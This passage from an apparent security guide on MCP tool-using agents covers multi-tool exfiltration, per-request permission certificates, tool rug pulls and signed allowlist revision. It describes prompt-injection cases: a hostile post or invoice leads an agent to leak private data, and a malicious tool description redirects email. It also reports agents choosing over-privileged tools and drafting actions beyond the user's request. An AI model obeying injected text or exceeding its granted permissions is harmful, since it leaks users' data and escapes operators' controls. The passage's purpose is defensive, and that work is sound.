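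3. It calls `create_draft` with a reply to Northfield that includes those prices.

The runtime permits every call because both tools are on version 17, and their definitions and code are the ones the officer approved. Even a check on the recipient's address would succeed, because Northfield is the right recipient. The auditor's evidence accurately shows three permitted calls under the correct list, but it doesn't show why the agent made them.

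The prices stay inside the company until an employee sends the draft. Her review is the only remaining defence, and she could easily miss the prices, because the draft has the expected recipient and subject and they may appear below a long quoted message.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe this pattern in general terms. An agent reads hostile text during an ordinary task, collects private data with one legitimate tool and discloses it with another. In their example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference, and one post tells the agent to read a file of account keys and email it to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user's files. The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 tools, on 370 servers, that could help in such an attack, though a complete attack also needs the other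 tools in the chain. *MCP-38* cites a demonstration that combined a file reader and a network tool to take data from private GitHub repositories.

### Why approved tools can be unsafe together

The officer approved `search_mail` because the agent has to read mail, and `create_draft` because it has to write replies. Each decision was reasonable, but together the two tools let the agent copy any message in the mailbox into a draft addressed to a stranger, which nobody decided to allow. A list of *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tools give 190 pairs to review, before counting longer chains or the order of the calls.

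*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports an automated search for such problems in 20 popular agent applications. The search found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, and 82.74% of these vulnerabilities required more than one tool. That share may not hold for vulnerabilities in general, because the search was designed to find multi-tool chains, but the results show that testing each tool separately would miss many vulnerabilities.

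One remedy is to control where data may go instead of which tools may run. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is:

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ ... ∩ B(xₖ)
```

`Pass(t)` is the widest budget the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that all the sets share. Data can therefore lose destinations but never gain them as it moves through a chain. For the invoice agent, Northfield's invoice might have the budget {employees, Northfield} and a competitor's quotation might have {employees}. A draft made from both has the budget {employees}, so the proxy that enforces the rule blocks it from being sent to Northfield.

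The proxy can't detect which parts of the model's context went into the draft, so it treats the draft as if it drew on all of them. As a result, once the agent has read one quotation, it can't write to any supplier until its context is cleared. In the tests, clearing the context between tasks reduced false alarms on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 of which were attacks. Without the budgets, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs. With them, attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The result depended on the descriptions of the tools and data sources. In a separate comparison, experts' descriptions blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked 27.3%. The invoice company would have to label its mail, because a single budget for the whole mailbox would either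 block every reply or protect nothing.

### Why a fixed list is broader than a task

An allowlist has to cover everything the agent may be asked to do in a month. When an employee asks whether one invoice matches the ledger, the agent doesn't need `create_draft` or access to the rest of the mailbox, but it has both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes broad allowlists to agents' main attraction, their flexibility, which tempts developers to provide every tool and credential at the start.

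Companies grant employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue those permissions for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a set of permissions when it assigns the work.

Agents also use permissions they don't need when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found, in simulations, that many models choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran 544 such scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege level to its description reduced these choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas adding irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, though,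 the label mainly delayed the choice of a more powerful tool until the ordinary tools had failed. A runtime that withholds the more powerful tool prevents its use whatever the model would choose.

An experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad permissions with permissions for a single task, using six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The benchmark flagged successful attacks more often under broad permissions, by 58.3 percentage points when the paired runs shared their early steps and by 33.3 points when they were independent. The experiment used one small model and 96 runs, and in one of the six tasks the agent never reached the hostile text. The researchers wrote the narrow permissions by hand, so the experiment measured the benefit of a correct narrow list but did not test whether software can produce one.

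### A certificate for each request

The most detailed proposal for producing one has two layers. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the lower layer, a gateway that enforces a company's standing policy. The gateway refuses anything the policy doesn't allow and leaves forbidden tools out of the list the model sees. A request to change data becomes a draft by default, and a person approves it through a separate interface that the agent's credentials can't open. For risky actions, the gateway can compute a digest of the tool, its arguments and the predicted impact. If the agent later submits different arguments, the digest no longer matches and the gateway won't execute the action automatically.

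Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, add a layer that narrows this policy for each request. The gateway derives a short-lived certificate from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's own earlier output can't contribute to it. Suppose an employee writes, "Draft a reply to Northfield about invoice 4471." The certificate might contain:

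```
{
  "requestHash": "(digest of the employee's message)",
  "intentClasses": ["read", "create"],
  "deniedIntentClasses": ["update", "delete", "export", "admin"],
  "resourceBounds": {"invoice": "4471", "supplier": "northfield"},
  "effectBounds": {"maxDrafts": 1},
  "reviewMode": "draft",
  "confidence": 0.86,
  "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T10:05:00Z"
}
```

The gateway first hides every tool that the request doesn't need. It then checks each proposed call, including its arguments, against the certificate. The search for packaging quotations falls outside the named invoice, so the gateway blocks it or prompts the employee to clarify her request. It must do the same if it can't determine how much a search would return.

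In a similar case in the paper, a user asks for a summary of an attachment whose text tells the agent to export all records. The certificate permits only reading and summarizing, so the export fails even if the model tries it.

The certificate cannot exceed the standing policy because of how the gateway combines them:

```
permitted = allowed by standing policy
            AND certificate valid
            AND call consistent with certificate
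```

A call must satisfy both the standing policy and the certificate, so adding the certificate can only remove calls. Even if an attacker made the certificate as broad as possible, the agent could make only the calls that the standing policy allows. The invoice agent's standing policy, version 17, does not allow it to send mail, so no request can make it do so. An expired or missing certificate leads to a refusal or a question rather than a return to the policy's full list.

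This guarantee holds only if every call goes through the gateway. To keep the agent within the employee's request, the certificate must also permit no more than she asked for in her message, and the gateway must not underestimate what a call will do.

Despite its name, the certificate is a record that the gateway keeps, and none of its listed fields is a signature. An auditor who distrusts the company would need the attested runtime to include the certificate's digest in its signed receipts, next to L17. The auditor could then check each call against the narrower limits.

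### The tests

Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks without a language model, 102 of them harmless and 74 hostile or ambiguous. OpenPort alone left a dangerous tool visible or accepted an unjustified action in all of those 74. Adding certificates that the researchers had written themselves prevented this in every case. But OpenPort alone had already prevented every unsafe execution, so the certificates reduced only improper drafts and the exposure of dangerous tools.

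Next, three open-weight models generated the certificates and the tool calls. The researchers ran 34 tasks three times on each model, for 306 trials. None of the 198 hostile or ambiguous trials ended in a completed unsafe action. The researchers didn't test OpenPort alone with the same models, so it's unclear how much the certificates contributed to that result.

The gateway did accept 40 drafts that went beyond the user's request. Zhu and Wang call this unsafe accepted authority, and its rate ranged from 0.0909 to 0.2727 across the models. In 24 of the drafts the agent raised an amount above what the user had asked for, and in 16 it disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. All 40 remained drafts, but a misleading draft still takes up a reviewer's time and may win her approval, as Northfield's would.

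The agents were not very useful. They completed none of the 108 harmless trials without human review and produced a reviewable draft in 36. A draft is the intended result for the invoice agent, so one in three is the fairer success rate. Most of the other failures (67) were malformed tool calls.

Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules, without running the models again:

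| Rule | Unsafe drafts accepted, of 198 | Harmless tasks with a draft, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificates | 40 | 36 |
| Strict check of limits | 15 | 15 |
| Strict check with standardized limits | 0 | 15 |

The strict check of limits blocked 21 of the 36 useful drafts and still let 15 unsafe ones through. Standardizing the limits as well blocked those 15 without blocking any more useful drafts. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may work less well on new attacks.

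### Reading the request correctly

Narrowing permissions for each request replaces the hard problem of resisting hostile text with the hard problem of working out exactly what the user authorized. In a separate test of 55 requests, the three models identified the general type of action 73% to 85% of the time but the correct resources only 18% to 58% of the time. If a model recognizes "create a payment" but omits the amount, it produces a certificate that permits any amount. If it makes the limits too narrow, the agent can't do what the user asked.

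Some requests are ambiguous. "Deal with this month's invoices" might or might not authorize a reply to every supplier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for broader permissions than the user intended. *ToolFence* (2026) limits one source of manipulation by deriving permissions only from the authenticated request and a reviewed list of tools, so a hostile tool description can't add permissions, but a language model still has to interpret the request.

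If the invoice agent starts work whenever mail arrives, there is no employee's message from which to derive a certificate, and the invoice can't supply one. For such routine work, the officer could write a template that allows the agent to read one new invoice, look up that supplier in the ledger, and draft one reply to the sender. For the last step, ToolFence has a suitable rule that requires an argument to come from a specified field in an earlier tool's result. Ordinary code can fill in the template without a model interpreting anything, so the company would need model-generated certificates only for unusual requests.

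### Harm within the request

Even a perfectly accurate certificate allows the combinations of tools that a task needs, and an agent can do harm with those combinations. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which a series of individually permitted actions could disclose too much. The agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A guard that tracked the total amount disclosed stopped every failure and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second model never disclosed too much, even without a guard.

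Some leaks can't be detected from a single run. Suppose the invoice agent may tell Northfield any payment date within the contract's 30 days, but must not reveal anything about the company's finances. In one run, a private email mentions a cash shortage and the agent offers the 28th. In another, identical except for that email, it offers the 14th. Both dates are permitted, but the agent's choice depends on the private email. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch this kind of leak, because the violation lies in the difference between runs.

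They also asked nine language models to judge the steps of similar leaks in a scheduling task. Eight never objected in 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three. When the models saw both runs together, Llama-4-Maverick detected the leak in 17 of 30 trials and the other eight detected it every time. These results show that such leaks can escape inspection. They don't show that the leaks are common, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 80 attempts to elicit one.

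Pandey and colleagues note that a company can prevent these leaks by generating each disclosure only from information the agent is allowed to use for that disclosure. The invoice company could have a separate session write the reply, with access to the invoice and the supplier's ledger entries but not to the mailbox.

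## What should happen when an approved tool changes?

The security officer approved `search_mail` once, but the mail provider can keep changing it while the agent uses it. Most such changes are legitimate. In a rug pull, however, a server offers a harmless tool to get approval and then maliciously changes it. The runtime often can't distinguish a legitimate change from a rug pull, so it needs a rule that works for both.

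### The rug pull

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) described rug pulls in MCP. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, pointed out that package repositories such as PyPI already had the same problem.

Invariant also built the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the tool that turned hostile was called `get_fact_of_the_day`.

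A changed description can do harm even if the agent never calls the changed tool. In another of Invariant's experiments, the coding agent Cursor had access to a legitimate email server and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent did so even when the user named a different recipient. A user reading the log would have seen only a call to the legitimate email tool.

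The runtime should compare a tool's description with a stored hash when it receives the tool's definition, and keep a changed definition from the model until somebody approves it. Invariant recommends making the comparison before executing the tool, but that is too late to stop this attack because the model has already read the description.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package on the public registry npm, was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. The package let agents send mail through the email service Postmark, but Postmark had not published it. Fifteen versions had worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added the hidden recipient. The addition was in the code that sent the message, so a digest of the tool's definition would not have revealed it. Users who had locked the package to an earlier version would not have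 received the new code.

### How often honest tools change

A runtime can't treat every tool change as an attack, because honest tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers from npm and compared each server's original tools with its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The most common changes were new tools and edited descriptions.

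The paper doesn't give the time between the first and latest versions, so these figures can't be converted into a monthly rate. The researchers also excluded servers they couldn't get running and did not try to determine which changes were malicious.

Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. The paper's introduction says that 20.7% of the servers were unavailable, but that figure is the drop in percentage points; 48.0% failed in week 12. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems as the servers evolved. The tests could detect errors but not whether a server's owner had abandoned it or just changed how clients connect to it.

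Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed MCP's official registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers. On average, 11.9% of servers changed their registry record within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed their record, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes.

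Because of this concentration, compounding the daily rate of change overestimates how quickly an audit goes out of date. The median daily rate was about 1.47%, which compounds to 35.8% of servers changed after 30 days, three times the measured figure. The calculation assumes that each change affects a new server, but the same servers change repeatedly.

Bharti observed registry records, not the tools themselves. A registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, separate from the definitions that the model reads. The mail provider could add `forward_to` to `search_mail`, or replace the tool's code, without editing the registry record. The study therefore measures how long a review of the registry's text stays current, which may be quite different from how long a review of a tool stays current.

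Its finding on the order of re-audits is still useful. In Bharti's tests, rechecking the 5% of servers whose descriptions had changed most often caught only 19.3% to 21.5% of the known servers whose descriptions changed in the following period, mainly because only 5% to 6% of servers had any previous description change to rank them by. This method also can't include servers that join the registry later, which accounted for about half of the description changes.

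Bharti instead recommends comparing digests, rereading a description whenever its digest changes, and regularly checking the whole registry. The invoice company uses only a few servers, so its runtime can make this comparison every time it fetches a definition. The officer then needs to read only the definitions that have changed.

An approval can also be out of date from the start. Bharti's scanner had issued 18,543 verdicts on registry descriptions, and 747 of them concerned text that the registry no longer showed. In 379 of those cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it. These counts come from one private system, but the officer could make the same mistake by reviewing an old copy of a definition. Before the runtime puts her approval into effect, it should check that the server still offers the text she read.

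### What MCP tells the runtime about a change

The notice that MCP's July 2026 revision provides for subscribed runtimes is short:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"
}
```

The notice doesn't identify the changed tool or include a digest. In the sequence that Model Context Protocol specifies, the runtime then requests the list again and receives the updated tools. The sequence has no step in which a person approves them.

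The required field `ttlMs` gives a hint, in milliseconds, of how long a runtime may keep its copy of the tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, on the official specification site, states that this is not a guarantee, since the server may change its tools sooner. A change notice makes the copy stale immediately, but if the runtime then fails to get a new list, it may keep using the old one.

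*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the `ttlMs` hint, explains that many servers and runtimes have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notices require. The hint lets them avoid unnecessary requests without such a connection. A malicious server could set a very long time, but McCaffrey considers this risk minimal because the runtime can ignore the hint. If a runtime pins definitions, an old copy is also the approved copy, but the runtime should still set its own maximum so that it learns of new definitions within a reasonable time.

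Finally, servers should return their tools in the same order whenever the list is unchanged. This recommendation is meant to help with caching, but it also prevents false alarms in a runtime that computes one digest for the whole list. Because servers may not follow it, a separate digest for each tool is safer. Separate digests also avoid a problem with long lists, which servers send in pages. If the list changes between requests, the runtime may receive a mixture of old and new pages.

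Suppose the invoice agent's runtime fetches the mail server's list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of five minutes. At 10:01, the provider replaces the code behind `search_mail`. At 10:02, the runtime's copy is still fresh and its digest is still D1, but the server is running code that nobody at the company has approved.

Now suppose that at 10:01 the provider adds `forward_to` to the definition and sends a notice. The runtime fetches the list again, computes D2 and finds that it doesn't match D1. The notice made the check happen sooner, but the comparison revealed the change. An honest server might send the same notice after correcting a spelling mistake, and a hostile server might send none.

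In April 2026, *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quoted security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani's warning that MCP allowed tools to change after approval without a notice or a new request for consent. The July revision still allows this, because servers don't have to support notices and a runtime receives them only if it subscribes.

MCP recommends that runtimes ask users to confirm sensitive operations. But users approve only a particular call, and an employee who confirms a search for "invoice 4471" may not know that the tool's description changed that morning.

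A server may also return different tools for different credentials. If the officer reviews the mail server through an administrator's account, she may see definitions that the agent never receives, or miss ones that it does. She should fetch the tool list with the agent's credentials.

### Four responses to a change

The provider of `search_mail` might correct a misspelled word in the description, add the optional parameter `forward_to`, or replace the code without changing the definition that the officer approved. The table shows the result of each change under four possible rules when the runtime checks only definitions.

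| Rule | Corrected spelling | New `forward_to` parameter | New code, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every change | searches stop until the officer approves | searches stop until the officer approves | the runtime doesn't notice |
| Accept changes signed by the same publisher | the agent uses the new text | the agent gains the parameter without review | the runtime doesn't notice |
| Ask again only if inputs or effects widen | the agent uses the new text | the runtime asks the officer | the runtime doesn't notice |
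| Keep the old version | the agent uses the old text | the agent uses the old definition | the agent gets the new code if the server is remote |

**Refusing every change** protects the agent from altered definitions, but even a spelling correction would stop the company from searching its mail until the officer had reviewed it. Because tools change often, she would be under constant pressure to approve changes quickly.

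Small edits to descriptions should not be exempt, because a hostile edit could be as short as an honest one, and even an honest edit can affect what a model does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a tool for finding train tickets accepted either a city or a station code. A revised description mentioned that another tool could supply the codes. The agent then looked up the code for only one station in each city and missed trains from the other stations, and its score fell from ten to five. Across the simulated changes, the researchers estimate that updating a tool's description lowered the score by an average of 0.81 points out of ten.

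**Accepting changes from the same publisher** keeps the agent working and delivers security fixes quickly. But it provides no protection if the publisher is dishonest, as in the `postmark-mcp` case, or if someone steals the publisher's signing key. ETDI requires approval of each new version even when the signature is valid. For the invoice agent, a signature would prove that the mail provider added the `forward_to` parameter, but the officer would still not want the agent to use it.

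**Asking only about wider inputs or effects** would produce fewer requests, but "wider" is hard to define. If it means that the new schema accepts some arguments the old one refused, the test gives the wrong answer for `search_mail`. The approved schema names one parameter, `query`, but doesn't forbid others, and JSON Schema permits them by default. The old schema therefore already accepts `forward_to` with any value. The new one requires that value to be text, so it accepts fewer inputs.

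The runtime should instead compare the lists of named parameters and treat any addition as a widening. It should also refuse arguments that the approved definition doesn't name. Otherwise, an attacker could describe `forward_to` in an invoice that the model reads, and a call that includes it would pass validation under the old schema. A publisher can make the restriction explicit by adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema.

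Effects are harder to check. An annotation may describe a tool as read-only, but under MCP, runtimes must not trust annotations unless they trust the server. The parameters don't reveal every new effect either. In Invariant's email attack, the harmful instruction was in the description, so a rule that examined only parameters and annotations would have accepted the tool.

**Keeping the old version** works best for a local server. The runtime continues to start the approved image, with the same definition and code, while the officer reviews the new one. With a remote server, the company can keep only the definition. The runtime shows the model the approved definition and refuses any call that includes `forward_to`. Ordinary searches still work because the parameter is optional. But the provider runs the new code, which could forward messages to a default address even when the agent omits the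 parameter.

An old version also has drawbacks. It keeps any security flaws that the new version fixes, and a remote provider may stop supporting it. It may also be less useful. In a test with real servers, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on historical ones. The lower score came from the older versions, although they present the result as evidence that changes to tools hurt agents. The tasks may have suited the newer tools better.

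Under any of the four rules, the runtime will miss new code behind an unchanged definition unless it has separate evidence of the code, such as an image digest for a local server or remote attestation for a remote one. Without such evidence, regular test searches might reveal a change in the results, but not that the provider had begun copying them elsewhere.

### Asking without causing approval fatigue

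Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many harmless ones. If the officer receives 40 requests a month and all are harmless for a year, she would reasonably expect the next to be harmless too, and might approve a rug pull along with the spelling corrections. Liu and colleagues and Bharti counted changes to servers, not requests to reviewers, so their figures don't show how many requests are too many.

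The runtime should send the request to the officer, not the employee. An employee waiting for an answer about an invoice has a strong reason to click "approve" and little reason to investigate a schema. In the meantime, the employee's agent should keep working with the approved definition, which removes most of the urgency.

Requests also need to show what changed. Invariant found that Cursor's confirmation window hid the full input to a tool, including a private key that the agent was about to send to an attacker. A user who clicked "approve" had not made an informed choice. When a definition changes, the officer should see the old and new text side by side, with additions highlighted and invisible characters shown.

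For the invoice agent, the company could combine the rules as follows:

1. The runtime compares every new definition with the approved digest before the model sees it.
2. If they differ, it keeps using the approved definition and refuses any argument that the definition doesn't name.
3. If the agent can't work with the approved definition, the runtime blocks the tool and alerts the officer.
4. Changes to wording wait for a weekly review. New parameters and changed annotations go to the officer separately, so that they don't get lost among the spelling corrections.
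5. A signed security fix goes to the front of the queue, but it still needs approval.

If Bharti's pattern also holds for tool definitions, a few servers will cause most of the requests. The officer could replace those servers with more stable ones or ask their publishers to release changes less often.

Publishers can also make changes easier to review by putting new powers in new tools. If the mail provider offered forwarding as `forward_mail` and left the definition of `search_mail` unchanged, the closed allowlist would exclude the new tool. The agent could keep searching mail under D1, and the officer would need to review `forward_mail` only if the company wanted to use it.

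## How is an allowlist revised safely?

The invoice agent's allowlist has stayed at version 17 while the tools on it changed. Suppose the company now has to create version 18. The finance team wants to add `export_ledger`, a tool that saves the supplier accounts as a file for the month-end report. The security officer wants to remove `packages.example`, because any stranger with an account there could receive the company's data.

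Signing version 18 doesn't cancel the signature on version 17, so an old copy would still pass the runtime's signature check. Suppose also that the company now runs several agents behind two gateways. It then has to replace the list in more than one place.

### Old lists and mixed lists

Software updates have the same problem. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for delivering updates safely even if an attacker controls the network or has stolen some of the signing keys. Three of the attacks described in The Update Framework's *Security* need no forged signature:

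- In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies a version older than one the client has already seen.
- In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the version the client already has, so the client never learns of a newer one.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that nobody ever published together.

Mixing versions could do the invoice company the most damage. Suppose it keeps its tools and hosts in separate signed files, and an attacker gives a gateway the tools file from version 18 and the hosts file from version 17. The agent can then export the ledger, which version 17 didn't permit, and upload it to `packages.example`, which version 18 doesn't permit.

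A gateway can prevent rollback to an older allowlist if the signed text includes a version number and the gateway refuses any number lower than the highest it has accepted. It must keep that highest number across restarts. The Docs.rs documentation for one TUF library describes an optional directory for this purpose. Without one, the library uses a temporary directory and deletes it afterwards, so the gateway could accept an older allowlist after a restart. A new gateway has no stored number, so whoever installs it should set a minimum version.

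The check is also easy to get wrong. According to Cybersecurity Help, TUF's Go implementation once had faulty rollback checks, which let an attacker force clients to install older software. The company can test its gateways by offering them version 17 after they have accepted version 18.

An attacker who can sign a list could give it a version number so high that gateways reject every later genuine list as old. TUF's designers call this a fast-forward attack, and it is one reason to require signatures from more than one key.

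### TUF's four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) divides signing among four roles, which its *Roles and metadata* explains. TUF was designed for software, so the last column of this table is an inference about how the roles could serve an allowlist.

| Role | What it signs | Possible use for an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the keys for every role, and how many must sign | the company's trust root |
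| Targets | the hashes and sizes of the files that clients want | the approved tools and hosts |
| Snapshot | the version numbers or hashes of all the targets files | which tools file belongs with which hosts file |
| Timestamp | the hash and size of the current snapshot | a short-lived statement that version 18 is the latest |

To check for a new list, a gateway first downloads the small timestamp file. If that file contains a new hash, the gateway downloads the snapshot and then any tools or hosts file that has changed. A gateway that received the mixed pair would find that the pair doesn't match the snapshot. A company that keeps its whole allowlist in one file doesn't need a snapshot, because one signature already covers the tools and hosts together.

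A server re-signs the timestamp file automatically, so the timestamp key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal. TUF uses a separate key for the snapshot so that the company can keep that one offline. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could hide version 18 by signing new timestamp files that point to the old snapshot, but couldn't forge a new list.

The timestamp file expires quickly and must be re-signed regularly, so a gateway can detect when an attacker has cut it off from updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a narrow threat. Re-signing matters more for an allowlist, since a gateway that never receives version 18 will keep permitting a host that the officer has removed.

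The root file can also require several signatures for one role. When only the officer's signature is required, a thief with the officer's key can forge a list. If the root file names three keys, held by the officer, the head of finance and the IT manager, and requires signatures from any two, the thief needs a second key. Each signer still has to review the change, because a second signature adds little protection if the signers approve whatever they receive.

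Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* uses TUF for releases of developer tools. It keeps TUF's rules for signatures, versions and expiry, and adds its own fields to the signed files. Those fields describe software to install, whereas an allowlist would need fields for permissions.

### From version 17 to version 18

The company could make the change in six steps:

1. An engineer writes the proposal as a change to version 17 and includes the digest L17. If somebody else revises the list first, the digest no longer matches and the engineer has to start again from the newer list. Otherwise, the proposal could silently undo the other change.
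2. The reviewers read the definition of `export_ledger`, record its digest and consider what the tool could do in combination with the others. They also look for tasks that still need `packages.example`, such as downloading exchange rates.
3. Two of the three keyholders sign the new list. The signed text includes the number 18 and the digest L17, which fixes the order of the two lists.
4. The company publishes the list and the gateways download it. They check the signatures and version numbers themselves, so they don't have to trust the server that delivers it.
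5. Each gateway activates the removals, and later the additions.
6. Each gateway signs a statement of the version number and digest that it is enforcing.

Uptane, which adapts TUF for vehicles, is a precedent for the last step. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that each of a car's small computers signs a statement about its software, and the main unit sends these statements in one report. A compromised gateway could still sign a false statement.

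### Removals first, additions later

Removals from the allowlist can take effect at once, but additions should wait for review. If the officer removes `packages.example` by mistake, a download fails and somebody complains. Mistakenly adding `export_ledger`, however, may let the accounts leave the company, and no later revision can bring them back.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for large organizations that uses this difference. Two people must sign any change that widens what agents may do. Either can impose a restriction alone, with immediate effect, and both sign it later. Goujon's reason is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. This is usually true, but blocking the host that supplies security updates would create one. The design is conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements.

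*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a similar rule in Progent, a system for restricting tool calls. Progent can narrow a policy silently but needs approval to expand it.

Gateways should evaluate a change to an allowlist by what it permits, because deleting text can allow more. For example, deleting a rule that blocks uploads to a site would allow those uploads.

The order also matters while the gateways hold different versions. Suppose gateway A still enforces version 17, gateway B has switched to version 18, and the agent can use either. The agent can then export the ledger through B and upload the file to `packages.example` through A. This is the same dangerous combination as in the mix-and-match attack, but an ordinary delay causes it.

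The company can prevent it by activating version 18 in two stages:

```
Stage 1: every gateway moves from 17 to 17 ∩ 18
Stage 2: every gateway moves from 17 ∩ 18 to 18
```

The list 17 ∩ 18 contains only what both versions permit, so it has neither `packages.example` nor `export_ledger`. During stage 1, the gateways together permit nothing outside version 17, and during stage 2 they permit nothing outside version 18. Stage 2 can't begin until every gateway has finished stage 1, so one unreachable gateway delays `export_ledger` for everyone. The delay is acceptable because the finance team can prepare one report by hand.

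### Work already under way

Suppose the removal reaches the gateways at 14:00, during a long session. The agent is comparing invoices with the ledger. A download from `packages.example` is waiting in a queue after a network error. A second agent is checking some of the invoices with permissions that the first agent passed to it. The company has three ways to treat this work:

| Treatment | The queued download | Advantage | Drawback |
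|---|---|---|---|
| Finish under version 17 | goes ahead | no work stops | the host stays available until the session ends |
| Recheck each call | the gateway refuses it | permitted work continues | a task may stop halfway |
| End the session | the runtime discards it | the model loses any hostile text it has read | work is lost, and a restart may repeat actions |

Letting an agent finish a task under the old allowlist is the least safe option. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recounts an example from OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance. A procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then drops, and the agent still completes the purchase under the earlier authorization. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action.

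In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of recheck on permissions to use data rather than on lists of tools. They switched a policy partway through agents' work, either from refusal to permission or from permission to refusal. Each treatment had 240 cases, and the new policy permitted the action in 120 of them.

| Treatment | Actions that broke the new policy, of 240 | Permitted actions completed, of 120 |
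|---|---|---|
| Keep using the old policy | 120 | 0 |
| Read the current policy again | 1 | 120 |
| Read it again and check the version before acting | 0 | 83 |

The first result follows from the design, because reversing the policy made the old policy wrong every time. The other two results show the drawback of a strict check, which stopped the one remaining violation but also blocked 37 permitted actions that failed its test of the policy version and the action's origin.

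In a separate test, the policy changed after the agents had proposed an action. The version check refused these outdated proposals, and even with one chance to correct them, the agents completed none of the 120 permitted actions. Agents that wrote their proposals from the new policy completed all 120. For the invoice agent, this suggests discarding any call that the new list affects and letting the model plan again.

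The runtime also has to check a queued call against the allowlist in force when the call runs. If a gateway approves the download at 13:59 and then queues it, the download has not been checked against version 18. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* attaches a number, called an authority epoch, to each approved action. The number rises whenever the agent's authority changes, and the gateway refuses any action with an old number. In a trading prototype, the gateway stopped such actions before they reached a simulated broker. A revision could still arrive between the gateway's last check and the action. To catch it, the system that carries out the action must check the number as it acts, but the researchers didn't test this stronger protection.

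A person's approval can go out of date too. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit budget. Two operations costing one credit each both pass the check, because each is checked against the 9 credits already spent, and together they raise spending to 11. An agent can also exceed the budget if an operation waits for a person's approval while others use up the remaining credits. Unless the runtime reserved credits for the waiting operation, it has to check the operation again before resuming it.

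Rechecking a waiting call against a revised allowlist should never give the call more authority. Suppose a hostile invoice leads the model to request `export_ledger` at 13:55, and the runtime keeps retrying the refused call. If the gateway checked only the current list, the call would succeed as soon as the tool was added. The design in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* stops a later policy from expanding a pending call's authority. A waiting call should therefore satisfy both the list in force when the model made it and the list in force when it runs.

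After an ordinary revision, the company can let the session continue and recheck each call. If it removed a tool or host because an attacker had taken it over, it should end the session, since the model may already have read hostile text that could influence its permitted calls. Restarting the agent may repeat actions it had already completed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point generates slightly different requests, which outside services treat as new. A duplicate payment would do more harm than a duplicate draft, so the runtime should keep a record of completed actions that survives the restart.

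### Permissions passed to a second agent

The second agent received its permissions from the first, so a revision has to reach it as well. Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, proposes a format for such permissions. At the start of a session, the company issues a signed envelope that lists what the agent may do and includes a digest of the current policy. If the agent delegates work, it signs a further statement of the other agent's permissions. The gateway checks the whole chain and applies this rule at each link:

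```
scope(n) ⊆ scope(n − 1)
```

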